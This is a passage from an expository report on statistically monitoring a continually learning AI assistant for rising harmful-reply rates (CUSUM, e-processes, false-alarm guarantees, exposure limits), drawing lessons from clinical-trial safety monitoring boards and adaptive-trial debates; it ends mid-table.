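### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published a solution in 1954. His CUSUM adds up the same log-likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

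$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

As in Wald's test, $f_1$ and $f_0$ give the probability of label $X_n$ at the 2% and 1% rates. While the rate is 1%, the total keeps falling back to zero. The assistant's good behavior therefore doesn't accumulate and offset later harm, so a rise in harm after three years is about as easy to detect as one in the first week.

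But each restart gives the total another chance to reach the limit, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. With a limit of $\ln 20$ and 100 labels a day, the assistant's CUSUM would give a false alarm roughly every two months. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer, but if monitoring went on forever, one would still be certain to happen eventually.

The frequency of false alarms depends on the limit. By a bound that goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, if the alarm sounds when the total reaches $\ln c$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $c$ observations. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) give a short proof that also works for e-processes in general. In betting terms, a new skeptic joins at every reply with a dollar of her own. After $n$ replies the skeptics have brought in $n$ dollars, so if harm is acceptable,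 their combined wealth is at most $n$ dollars on average. If the alarm sounds when their combined wealth reaches 100,000 dollars, they must have brought in at least 100,000 dollars on average by then, which takes an average of at least 100,000 replies. CUSUM tracks only the richest skeptic, who never has more than all of them combined, so its alarm sounds no earlier.

The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5. At 2% the total climbs by 0.0039 per reply, so dividing 11.5 by 0.0039 gives an estimated delay of about 2,900 replies before the alarm, or 29 days at 100 labels a day. Shin and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average delay that allows for chance variation, which here is about 3,600 replies.

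This limit is stricter than necessary in this example, because the bound can be very conservative for CUSUM, as Shin and colleagues warn. If the rate before the rise is exactly 1%, a closer calculation gives an average time to a false alarm of about 40 million replies. A limit of about $\ln 250$ would be enough for an average of 100,000, and would cut the delay to about 1,200 replies. But an operator needs a good model of the assistant's normal behavior to tune the limit this way, and a system that keeps learning may not have stable normal behavior. In that case, Shin and colleagues recommend using the skeptics' combined wealth as the alarm, which has the same guarantee as CUSUM at the same limit and reaches that limit sooner.

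### A false alarm ever, or false alarms rarely

Limiting the chance of ever giving a false alarm is a different guarantee from limiting how often false alarms occur, even with the same bets and alarm threshold. In Xu's work on loan models, a product of monthly evidence from a fixed start has at most a 5% chance of ever falsely reaching the threshold of 20. A version that restarts every month, with the same threshold, takes at least 20 months on average to give a false alarm.

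*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) shows that limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is a much stronger guarantee than a long average wait before one. If there is a 95% chance that a false alarm never comes, the average wait for one is infinite. But a long average wait does not make it likely that a false alarm never comes. For example, a rule that raises alarms at random, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 per reply, takes 100,000 replies on average to raise one but is certain to do so eventually.

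A long average wait can also hide early false alarms. Suppose a rule raises an alarm on the first reply half the time and otherwise waits 200,000 replies. Its average wait is just over 100,000 replies, but half of all operators would get a false alarm immediately. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) and *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) therefore add limits on the chance of a false alarm by any given time. The skeptics' combined wealth already provides such a limit. If the alarm sounds when that wealth reaches 100,000 dollars, the chance of a false alarm within the first 5,000 replies is at most 5%. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) caps the chance of a false alarm in any window of, say, 30 days, which may be easier to explain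 to managers.

For a system that may turn harmful late, a guarantee that false alarms will be rare seems better than a stricter one that limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to, say, 5%. An operator can respond to an alarm by pausing learning, investigating and restarting the alarm, so a false alarm every few years does little harm, whereas every extra day that the stricter guarantee delays detection exposes users to harm. An operator who restarts the alarm after a false one must also accept another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the stricter guarantee does not hold across restarts. The stricter guarantee makes more sense when the response would be hard to reverse, such as withdrawing the system for good.

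Most designs fix the false alarm rate and then minimize the detection delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, considers the reverse, fixing the delay and then minimizing the false alarm rate. This order seems more natural when delay harms users. Suppose the operator sets the longest acceptable delay at ten days, in which reviewers can label 1,000 replies. A CUSUM with a limit of about $\ln 100$ meets that target on average and gives a false alarm roughly once a year. If reviewers labeled twice as many replies, 200 a day, the operator could raise the limit and keep the ten-day delay, with a false alarm only about once in 30 years.

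### Sharing one dollar among many starts

A compromise keeps the 5% guarantee and still copes with late changes. A new skeptic joins at every reply, but all the skeptics share a single dollar. The one who joins at reply $s$ gets a fixed share $\pi_s$, and the shares add up to 1. Their combined wealth is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies again. The shares also set an error budget for the whole deployment, since each start uses up part of the 5%.

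The shares have to shrink over time, so a skeptic who joins late has very little to bet with. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, choose shares that shrink about as slowly as possible. After $n$ replies, the part of the dollar left for skeptics who have yet to join is

$$R_n = \frac{1}{\log_2(n+2)}$$

This part shrinks each time a new skeptic joins, and she receives the difference. After 10,000 replies, about 7.5 cents are left for all later skeptics.

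The skeptic who joins after 10,000 replies starts with less than a millionth of a dollar. To reach 20 dollars on her own, she needs log evidence of $\ln(20/\pi_s) = 17.0$, which takes about 4,300 replies at the 2% rate. The alarm usually sounds sooner because the skeptics who joined around the same time are winning too. The table gives the approximate number of labeled replies between a rise to 2% and the alarm.

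| Alarm | Promise about false alarms | Rise at the start | Rise after 10,000 replies | Rise after 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single e-process, limit 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever giving one | 770 | 8,700 | 80,000 |
| Shared dollar, limit 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever giving one | 1,000 | 4,300 | 5,000 |
| CUSUM, limit $\ln 100{,}000$ | At least 100,000 replies on average before one | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900 |

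With a shared dollar, the delay in detecting a change grows only with the logarithm of the time before it. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any alarm with a bounded chance of ever being false, even when the exact behavior before and after the change is known. In their experiments on changes in a model's inputs, their monitor took a median of 51 images to signal when corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, compared with 245 for an earlier monitor without restarts.

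The operator of a learning system has the advantage of knowing when updates happen. If a new skeptic joins only at each update, there are fewer skeptics and each gets a larger share. With an update every five hours, about 480 would have joined by the time reviewers had labeled 10,000 replies, and the delay would fall from 4,300 replies to about 3,400.

### When the harm is very rare

All these alarms get most of their evidence from harmful replies. In the example, a single e-process with a limit of 20 sounds after about 15 harmful replies at the 2% rate, and CUSUM with a limit of $\ln 100{,}000$ sounds after about 60. Those numbers hardly change if the harm is much rarer. Suppose one reply in a million leads to someone's death, and an update doubles that rate. The e-process would still need about 15 deaths among the labeled replies, which means labeling nearly 8 million replies at the new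 rate. At 100 a day, that would take more than 200 years. Labeling all 10,000 daily replies would cut it to about two years, but the alarm would still sound only after about 15 deaths.

Detecting a larger rise in the death rate takes fewer deaths. A skeptic who bets on a tenfold rise multiplies her money by ten at each death, so two deaths in quick succession would set off the alarm. Even so, an alarm that goes off only after two deaths offers little protection.

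A clean record is also weak evidence. If reviewers find no cases in 10,000 replies, an ordinary 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. For the assistant, a rate that high could mean three deaths a day. Estimates are also imprecise when events occur but are uncommon. In Xu's simulations, cutting the expected number of events from 150 a month to 10 made the intervals for one measure of a model's accuracy more than three times as wide after three years.

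Labeling errors make the problem worse. If one reply in a million is truly deadly and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless reply in 10,000 as deadly, they will produce about 100 false cases for every real one. Counting a more common warning sign, such as dangerous instructions that a filter blocked, would give more data. But this helps only if the warning sign rises and falls with the harm itself, and that relationship could change as the system learns.

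So for rare and severe harms, the operator has to limit exposure, meaning how many replies an unproven version can give. Expected harm is the rate of harmful replies multiplied by the number of replies, and the operator directly controls the number of replies. Suppose a new version gave no deadly replies in 10,000 tests on realistic requests, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 3 in 10,000. If it handles 1% of the assistant's traffic, the expected number of deaths is at most about one a month, compared with three a day at full traffic. That may still be far too many, in which case the version shouldn't handle such requests at all. To keep the same monthly limit at full traffic, the operator would need a million tests without a deadly reply.

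## The record of clinical trials: what safety monitoring boards do

When a clinical trial's results cross a statistical limit, its data and safety monitoring board meets, weighs the results against everything else it knows about the treatment, and advises the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) on whether to stop it. Boards have done this for almost sixty years, so their record shows how people respond to an alarm and the downsides of their decisions.

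### Why outsiders watch the data

The idea of a safety monitoring board dates from 1967, when a panel led by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute on running large trials at many hospitals. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains that somebody had to check the results during a trial to keep patients safe, but the people who designed or ran the trial were unlikely to judge the results objectively. The panel therefore recommended a formal committee that included outside experts.

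Most early boards oversaw government trials of treatments meant to prevent deaths or heart attacks. Drug companies widely adopted them in the 1990s. FDA rules still require a board only for emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent, although the agency strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious illness. *Data and Safety Monitoring*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, mentions cheaper options for smaller or safer trials, such as a single independent monitor or a written plan for a named member of the research team to check the data.

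### How a review works

The sponsor appoints the board, usually doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician. Apart from payment for their work on the board, members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The FDA also advises against appointing people known to have strong views on the treatment. This can exclude some of the best-informed candidates, and the agency warns that too strict a definition of independence would leave a board that knows too little about the trial.

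Before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls, the members agree to a charter. It sets out when they will meet, which data they will see, who can vote, how many members make a quorum, and what they can recommend. It also contains the statistical limits. Agreeing early matters because someone who has already seen the results could choose rules that favor one side.

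An independent statistician then prepares each report. This person sees which patients received which treatment but, unlike the board's own statistician, has no vote. The report has an open part, with pooled figures such as enrollment, dropouts and late data, and a closed part that compares outcomes between the treatment groups. The meeting is divided the same way. The sponsor and the trial's doctors can attend the open session, and they often have information the board needs. Only the board and the independent statistician attend the closed session.

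The secrecy keeps the comparison between groups fair. If doctors learned that the new drug was doing better, they might steer their sickest patients toward it or stop enrolling people who could get the placebo. Relabeling the groups "A" and "B" doesn't solve the problem, and the FDA treats data labeled this way as unblinded.

After the closed session, the board decides what to recommend, by consensus or by vote. Usually it advises the sponsor to continue as planned. It can also recommend ending the trial, suspending it until a question is resolved, lowering the dose, excluding patients who seem at particular risk, or telling participants about a newly discovered danger. When it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only as much data as the decision requires, in case the trial continues. The sponsor makes the final decision.

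Review by a safety monitoring board is slow. The board for *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, a trial of body cooling after cardiac arrest, has to meet at least once a year, although it can recommend stopping the trial at any time. The FDA doubts that a board is practical for trials that finish quickly. An AI system that changes every five hours is a much more extreme case, since a board that met twice a year would have nearly 900 new versions to review at each meeting. The board could set the rules for an automatic alarm and review how well they were working, but it would meet too rarely to raise the alarm itself.

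### Current guidance

The FDA's 2024 draft would replace its 2006 guidance and responds to changes in practice since then, such as boards that oversee a drug's whole development program and boards that carry out planned changes in adaptive trials. The draft appears not to be final yet, so the 2006 version is probably still the agency's official advice. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated article from a company that works for trial sponsors, describes the draft as neither final nor in effect.

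Regulators agree on common international standards through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its 1998 statistical guideline, E9, covers interim analyses and the boards that review them. Its guideline on good clinical practice, E6, most recently revised in January 2025, describes the board's role much as the FDA does. A sponsor may set up a board, which then recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The European Medicines Agency has had its own guideline on boards since 2005. None of these documents gives a board the power to end a trial against the sponsor's wishes.

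### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomized those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. So by the measure doctors were using, the drugs worked in the patients the trial compared.

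In April 1989, less than two years after enrollment began, the investigators followed the board's advice and stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Their 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 1,498 patients followed for ten months on average. Of the 755 who took either drug, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 (3.5%) of the 743 who took a placebo. A second phase tested a third drug, moricizine. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

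Doctors outside the trial had little chance of noticing this, because some heart attack survivors die suddenly anyway and each death looked like a result of the disease. The FDA draft explains that when an event also happens without the drug, as heart attacks do in older people, the harm can be detected only by comparing rates between groups. By contrast, a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, can be enough to implicate a drug.

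Similarly, an AI assistant that keeps learning would give some harmful replies even if it stopped learning, so no single bad reply can show that learning has made it worse. The nearest equivalent of a placebo group would be a random sample of users whose replies come from a frozen copy of the assistant, which no longer learns.

The trial also shows that a convenient measure can mislead. The drugs improved the sign that doctors monitored but more than doubled the death rate, so an alarm that tracked only that sign would not have gone off.

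### The Women's Health Initiative

Hormone therapy posed a different problem, because researchers expected it to prevent some diseases and cause others. The Women's Health Initiative gave estrogen plus progestin to 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 and a placebo to another 8,102. Its monitoring plan had a separate limit for each major disease and a specific limit for breast cancer, the main worry. It also had a global index, which counted the first of these events to happen to each woman: coronary heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast cancer, colorectal cancer, endometrial cancer, hip fracture, or death from another cause.

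The plan called for considering an early stop if breast cancer crossed its limit and the index also pointed toward harm. Both happened by the board's meeting on May 31, 2002. The z-score for breast cancer was 3.19 against a limit of 2.32, and the index was at 1.62 in the direction of harm. The trial ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, the investigators reported in *JAMA* in July 2002, these were the differences from placebo:

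| Outcome | Difference per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 7 more |
| Stroke | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 5 fewer |
| Global index | 19 more |

An index is useful for monitoring a system that can do several kinds of damage, because small increases in several harms can all go undetected when each has its own limit. But an index needs weights, and this one counted a hip fracture the same as a death. It was also only a supporting measure, and its z-score of 1.62 would not have reached the usual threshold of 1.96 even if the data had been analyzed only once.

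Well before 2002, the board had seen that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots were more common among women taking hormones, but not by enough to cross a limit. In 2000 and again in 2001, the board had the investigators write to participants about the increases, and the trial continued because the balance of risks and benefits remained uncertain. The 8,506 women in the hormone group spent about another two years in the trial after the first letter. At the average excess of 19 per 10,000 a year, that amounts to roughly 30 more women with one of the outcomes in the index. But stopping earlier would have produced a weaker result, which might not have persuaded doctors to stop prescribing the same hormones to millions of women outside the trial.

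### A board that waited

The Coronary Drug Project, one of the first trials to follow the Greenberg panel's advice, tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. Early on, fewer men were dying on clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol, than on the placebo. The z-score passed 1.96 more than once, so the difference would have counted as statistically significant in a single conventional test. The monitoring committee knew that repeated looks at the data produce such results by chance, and let the trial continue. After five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

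If the committee had stopped the trial when early results favored clofibrate, doctors might have prescribed the drug for years in the belief that it prevented deaths. But those results suggested a benefit, so the risk of waiting was that men in the placebo group would get a useful drug later. The case for waiting is much weaker when early results suggest harm.

### How much early stopping exaggerates

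Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the benefit, even when the treatment works. *Interpretation of Clinical Trials That Stopped Early* (Viele, McGlothlin and Broglio, 2016) gives the example of a trial of electric fields for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. In an interim analysis of the first 315 patients, those who received the treatment died or had their cancer progress at 0.62 times the rate of the control group. An analysis of the data then available from all the patients gave 0.69, which is still a benefit but a smaller one.

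*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. So if the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, a stopped trial would typically report a cut of 43%, and if they found no effect, it would report a cut of 29%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no statistically significant benefit.

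The gap depended heavily on how many outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, a trial had recorded when it stopped:

| Events when the trial stopped | Relative risk compared with completed trials |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | 0.37 times |
| 200 to 500 | 0.65 times |
| More than 500 | 0.88 times |

Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

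Several prominent trial statisticians rejected this analysis in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in *JAMA*. They objected mainly that the way the two groups were chosen guaranteed a difference between them. Suppose ten identical trials test the same drug. Chance will make some results better than others, and the trials with the best results are the most likely to cross a limit and stop. Comparing those with the rest will always show a gap, even if the average of all ten is right. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that leaving out the stopped trials would itself create a bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but called the bias modest and pointed out that statisticians can correct for it. They thought it should have little influence on whether to stop a trial that might be saving lives.

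Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied with a comparison that avoids part of the objection. They measured the stopped trials against the average of all trials, including the stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. That gap is about half the original but still far from trivial. They also argued that the average of published trials may itself be too favorable, because disappointing trials are less likely to be published and an apparent success can discourage anyone from running another trial.

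A simulation can settle part of this dispute, because the researcher knows the true effect. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials modeled on typical ones that had stopped early. Those that crossed the limit at their single interim look had recorded a median of 72 events and overstated the reduction in risk by a median of 14.9 percentage points. Large trials that stopped with a median of 588 events overstated it by 2.3 points. Even small trials that ran to completion overstated it by 5.3 points if they found a significant benefit. Liu and Garrison estimate that keeping the error below five points requires about 250 events.

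Those figures depend on an estimate of how often new drugs work, which Liu and Garrison took from a panel of eight doctors and pharmacists. With more pessimistic assumptions, the typical error rose to 23.9 points. But the pattern agrees with the data from real trials and partly supports both sides, because the exaggeration is large when a trial stops after a few dozen events and small when it stops after several hundred. Raising the stopping threshold from the usual z-score of 2.78 to 4 helped less than one might expect, still leaving an error of 11.1 points. Although the estimated size of the benefit was often wrong, fewer than 1% of the simulated trials that stopped for benefit involved a harmful drug.

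Bassler and colleagues point out that the same distortion affects evidence of harm. Suppose learning has raised the assistant's rate of harmful replies from 1% to 1.3%, and reviewers use Pocock's limit of 31 harmful replies among the first 2,000. If the alarm sounds at that point, the measured rate will average about 1.7%, making the increase seem more than twice as large as it is. If reviewers instead tested only once, after 10,000 labels, the measured rate when an alarm sounded would average about 1.34%. An operator can reasonably pause learning in response to the early alarm, but should not use the rate measured at that point to decide whether to discard months of improvements.

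### Guides or commands

Boards treat statistical limits as guides because a limit usually concerns one outcome, while the board has to judge the treatment as a whole. The board may know that the latest deaths are missing from the report, that another trial of a similar drug has just found a serious danger, or that a drug with a worrying side effect also seems to be saving lives. In the last case, the FDA accepts in its draft that a board may want to measure the harm more precisely before acting. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reports that the agency's final 2019 guidance on adaptive trials similarly allows a monitoring committee's recommendations to depart from the planned algorithm.

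The second hormone trial in the Women's Health Initiative shows why a fixed rule may be too narrow. It tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. By late 2003, the results had not crossed any limit, but women taking estrogen were having more strokes, and the drug did not appear to protect them against heart disease. The board could not agree on whether to stop the trial. The US National Institutes of Health, which sponsored it, ended it early in 2004. The final results showed about 12 more strokes per 10,000 women a year. If the trial had continued until the results crossed a limit, women would have stayed on a treatment that increased their risk of stroke and was unlikely to prevent heart disease.

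Discretion has drawbacks too. A false-alarm guarantee holds only if people follow the stopping rule, and nobody can calculate the error rate of a board that stops when its members feel uneasy. Viele and colleagues note that a trial that stops for success without a planned rule is hard to interpret rigorously. Of the 91 trials that Bassler and colleagues studied, 22 stopped this way. Members who have seen the results can also find reasons for whatever they already want to do. For this reason, under the FDA draft, a board shouldn't redesign a trial after seeing unblinded data, and planned changes should be put in writing beforehand.

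It is also hard to learn from a board's mistakes, because when a board stops a trial, nobody finds out what the remaining data would have shown. Steven Goodman, one of the statisticians who criticized the Bassler study, says in I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* (2009) that second-guessing a board is easy and that each decision has to be judged on its own merits. Judging each decision separately is fair to the members, but it makes their judgment hard to test.

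The strength of these arguments depends on whether the board stops before a limit or continues past it. Stopping early for benefit increases the chance of a false claim of benefit, but continuing past the limit cannot, provided the treatment still has to pass a later one. With harm, continuing past the limit leaves people exposed to a danger the rule was meant to catch, while stopping early risks only an unnecessary halt. For a learning AI system, it makes sense to let reviewers halt learning before the alarm sounds but require written reasons from anyone who wants to continue afterward.

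## Disputes over adaptive trials, and when further learning stops being worth its cost

Most of the trials described so far could stop early, but until they did, each new patient had the same chance of getting each treatment. In a trial with response-adaptive randomization, those chances change as results arrive, so that more patients get the treatment that seems to be working. This is medicine's closest match to an AI system that learns from its users. That system also uses early results to treat the next person better, and its actions determine what data it gets next. Statisticians have argued about the method for forty years, partly because doctors first used it on newborn babies and partly because of what happened in that trial.

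### A trial with one baby in the control group

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen and returns it to the body. In the early 1980s, several hospitals reported that ECMO saved more than 80% of newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a severe lung condition. Doctors believed that at least 80% of these babies died with standard ventilator care. Ware (1989) explains in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan wanted a randomized comparison but had strong ethical objections to giving half the babies a treatment that seemed to be failing.

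Their design worked like drawing balls from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the doctors drew a ball, gave that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survived, they added another ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, they added one for the other treatment. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got standard care and died. The next eight all got ECMO and survived, and by the tenth baby the chance of drawing ECMO was 10 in 11. The team then treated two more babies with ECMO, who also survived, bringing the totals to eleven babies on ECMO and one on standard care.

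The trial worked as its designers intended. They had calculated that ten babies would give at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment if survival differed by 40 percentage points. But the design always produced a winner, so if the treatments had been equally good, ECMO would still have won half the time. The one baby in the control group was also the sickest in the trial and might have died with either treatment. Meanwhile, another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

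Statisticians disagreed about how strong the evidence was. Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, report that the p-value, the probability of a result at least this favorable if ECMO made no difference, is either 0.62 or 0.051. The first treats the group sizes as fixed, as most standard tests do. The second counts the lopsided group sizes as evidence, since so many babies got ECMO because earlier babies had survived.

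Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided they needed another trial. They assigned babies to the two treatments in equal numbers until four babies in one group had died, and then gave all later babies the other group's treatment. Of the first 19 babies, all nine on ECMO survived, as did six of the ten on standard care. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and 19 survived. The hospitals' records had suggested that about 85% of such babies would die with standard care, but only 40% did in the trial, which shows how unreliable a comparison with past patients can be.

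Some statisticians criticized this design because the 20 babies in the second phase had no control group from the same period. They thought randomization should have continued. Ware replied that after the first 19 babies, even a neutral starting assumption gave only a 1% chance that ECMO was worse. Donald Berry, in a comment published with the paper, argued instead that earlier evidence was already strong enough to make it unethical to give any baby standard care. The doctors sought consent only for ECMO, so they did not tell the parents of babies in the control group about the study.

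Neither trial ended the argument. In the 1990s British doctors ran a larger one, which confirmed the benefit. *Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that they randomly assigned newborns either to referral to one of five ECMO centers or to standard care. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review that pooled four trials with 244 newborns, in which 77% survived with ECMO and 44% without it. If about half of those babies got standard care, the difference amounts to roughly 40 deaths, some of which a more convincing first trial might have prevented.

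### The argument over adaptive randomization

The usual argument for response-adaptive randomization is that people in a trial are patients too, and fewer of them should get the worse treatment. A common version of the method, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, gives each treatment to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the best one. In 2011 the statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin simulated a modified version and concluded that it offered patients little or no benefit. Splitting patients more unevenly between treatments makes a trial's results less precise for its size, so the trial may need more patients, and more of them can then end up with the worse treatment.

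Proschan and Evans also worry about changes over time. Imagine a trial that gives nine of its first ten patients the new treatment and nine of its next ten the old one. If patients in the second half are sicker for some other reason, the new treatment will look better than it is. The statistician can compare the treatments within each half and average the two results, but then the variance is 2.8 times as large as with equal groups:

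$$\frac{1/9 + 1/1}{1/5 + 1/5} \approx 2.8$$

The trial would need 2.8 times as many patients for the same precision. Proschan and Evans suspect that something like this happened in I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, where 57% of patients on one drug had tumors of a particular type, compared with 28% of the control group.

Their other objection is that the assignments can reveal the results that a monitoring board keeps secret. A doctor who sees most new patients getting one drug can guess that it is doing better, and may unconsciously delay enrolling a patient until that patient seems likely to get the "right" treatment.

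Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A historical note*, publish a reply to Korn and Freidlin that missed a journal's deadline in 2011. Its main argument is that the critics had tested one method and condemned them all. It compares designs with the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference, because a design that spares some patients may need to enroll others to make up for lost precision. These are its results for a treatment that raises the success rate from 20% to 35%:

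| Design | Patients needed | Share getting the worse treatment | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| Fixed two-to-one split | 240 | 33% | 168 |
| Korn and Freidlin's method | 218 | 32% | 152 |
| A more cautious adaptive method | 210 | 43% | 150 |

The cautious method does best partly because it keeps the groups close to equal in size. For yes-or-no outcomes, equal groups are not always the most informative, so a small shift can both improve precision and help patients. But the gain is nine fewer failures out of 159, which seems modest for a method that makes a trial harder to run and explain.

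Trial designers have learned from the Michigan ECMO trial. In *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 trials that had planned to use the method, and found none between the Michigan trial and 2003. In 88% of the trials, patients' chances of getting each treatment stayed fixed for an initial period, typically for the first fifth of the patients, and 19 trials reserved a fixed share of patients for the control group throughout. The trials with enough information used 22% fewer patients on average than planned. That figure is weaker evidence for adaptive randomization than it seems, because most of the trials could also stop early, which reduces the number of patients used however they are assigned.

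Wilson and colleagues also found that 83% of the published results did not account for changes over time, and that three-quarters of the trials lacked a clear description of how interim data were kept confidential. Proschan and Evans had warned about both dangers. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, found a similar gap in the research on methods. Among the studies where each question was relevant, 26 of 32 measured the chance of detecting an effect, but only eight of 35 measured whether the estimated effect was biased.

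The two sides have moved closer. In *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization*, from In the Interim…, Proschan and Scott Berry, who supports the method, share concerns about using it in trials with only two treatments and see possible gains when there are several. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) say in the editorial *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that the debate is moving from whether to use the method to how and when to use it. They mention two approved drugs, one for insomnia and one for Alzheimer's disease, whose pivotal evidence came from such trials.

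### A forecast that later data overturned

A trial can also adapt by stopping when it looks likely to fail. In 2015 the drug company Biogen began two trials of aducanumab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, with about 3,300 patients in all. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design. In March 2019 a planned futility analysis predicted that the drug would not work, and Biogen ended both trials. Six months later the company announced that the prediction had been wrong.

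*Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that Biogen had obtained another three months of data and realized that EMERGE looked successful when analyzed separately. In EMERGE, patients' symptoms had worsened by 1.74 points on placebo and 1.35 on the high dose, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. The scale runs to 18 points, so the benefit was small. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?*, a review of the drug's prospects in poorer countries, reports that patients on the high dose in ENGAGE did slightly worse than those on placebo. Ten of the 11 members of the US drug regulator's advisory committee voted against the drug and the other abstained, but the regulator approved it in June 2021.

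The futility analysis had two weaknesses. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* notes that it pooled data from both trials, whose results turned out to conflict. The treatment had also changed during the trials. People with a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling on the drug started on lower doses, but Biogen later allowed them the same doses as everyone else, so a forecast from early patients could underestimate the effect on later ones. This change may not explain the success of EMERGE, since it also applied to ENGAGE, but it does make the forecast less reliable.

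Stopping also made the mistake hard to correct, because only 874 of the 1,643 patients in EMERGE and 938 of the 1,653 in ENGAGE completed the study.

An operator who halts learning because recent updates have achieved nothing could make a similar mistake. If the training method or feedback has changed since then, those updates are weak evidence of what the next ones will achieve. To be able to correct the mistake, the operator should keep the latest checkpoint and a way to test further updates away from users.

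### How many people to test on

A trial that is too small can choose the wrong treatment for everyone who comes later, and one that is too large needlessly gives more people the worse treatment. In 1963 the statisticians Francis Anscombe and Theodore Colton each proposed balancing these harms by counting everyone who will ever need the treatment. This number, $N$, is called the patient horizon. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) explains that it includes the people in the trial. Everyone else gets whichever treatment did better in the trial.

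In the simplest version, the trial gives each of two treatments to $n$ people. The better treatment improves the average outcome by $d$, and outcomes vary between people with a standard deviation of $s$. During the trial, $n$ people get the worse treatment and lose $d$ each, for a total loss of $nd$. Afterward, the remaining $N-2n$ people lose $d$ each if the trial picked the worse treatment.

The chance of a wrong pick depends on the size of the trial. Each group's average has a variance of $s^2/n$, so the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The worse treatment looks better only if chance shifts that difference by more than $d$ in the wrong direction, which has probability $\Phi(-d\sqrt{n}/(s\sqrt{2}))$. The expected loss is therefore

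$$L(n) = nd + (N-2n)\,d\,\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The first part grows with $n$, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best trial size.

Suppose the assistant's operator has two versions, one of which gives seriously harmful replies 1% of the time and the other 2%, but doesn't know which is which. Then $d = 0.01$ and $s$ is about 0.12. At 10,000 replies a day, the best trial sizes are:

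| How long the choice will matter | Replies, $N$ | Best number per version, $n$ | Chance of picking the worse version | Expected extra harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
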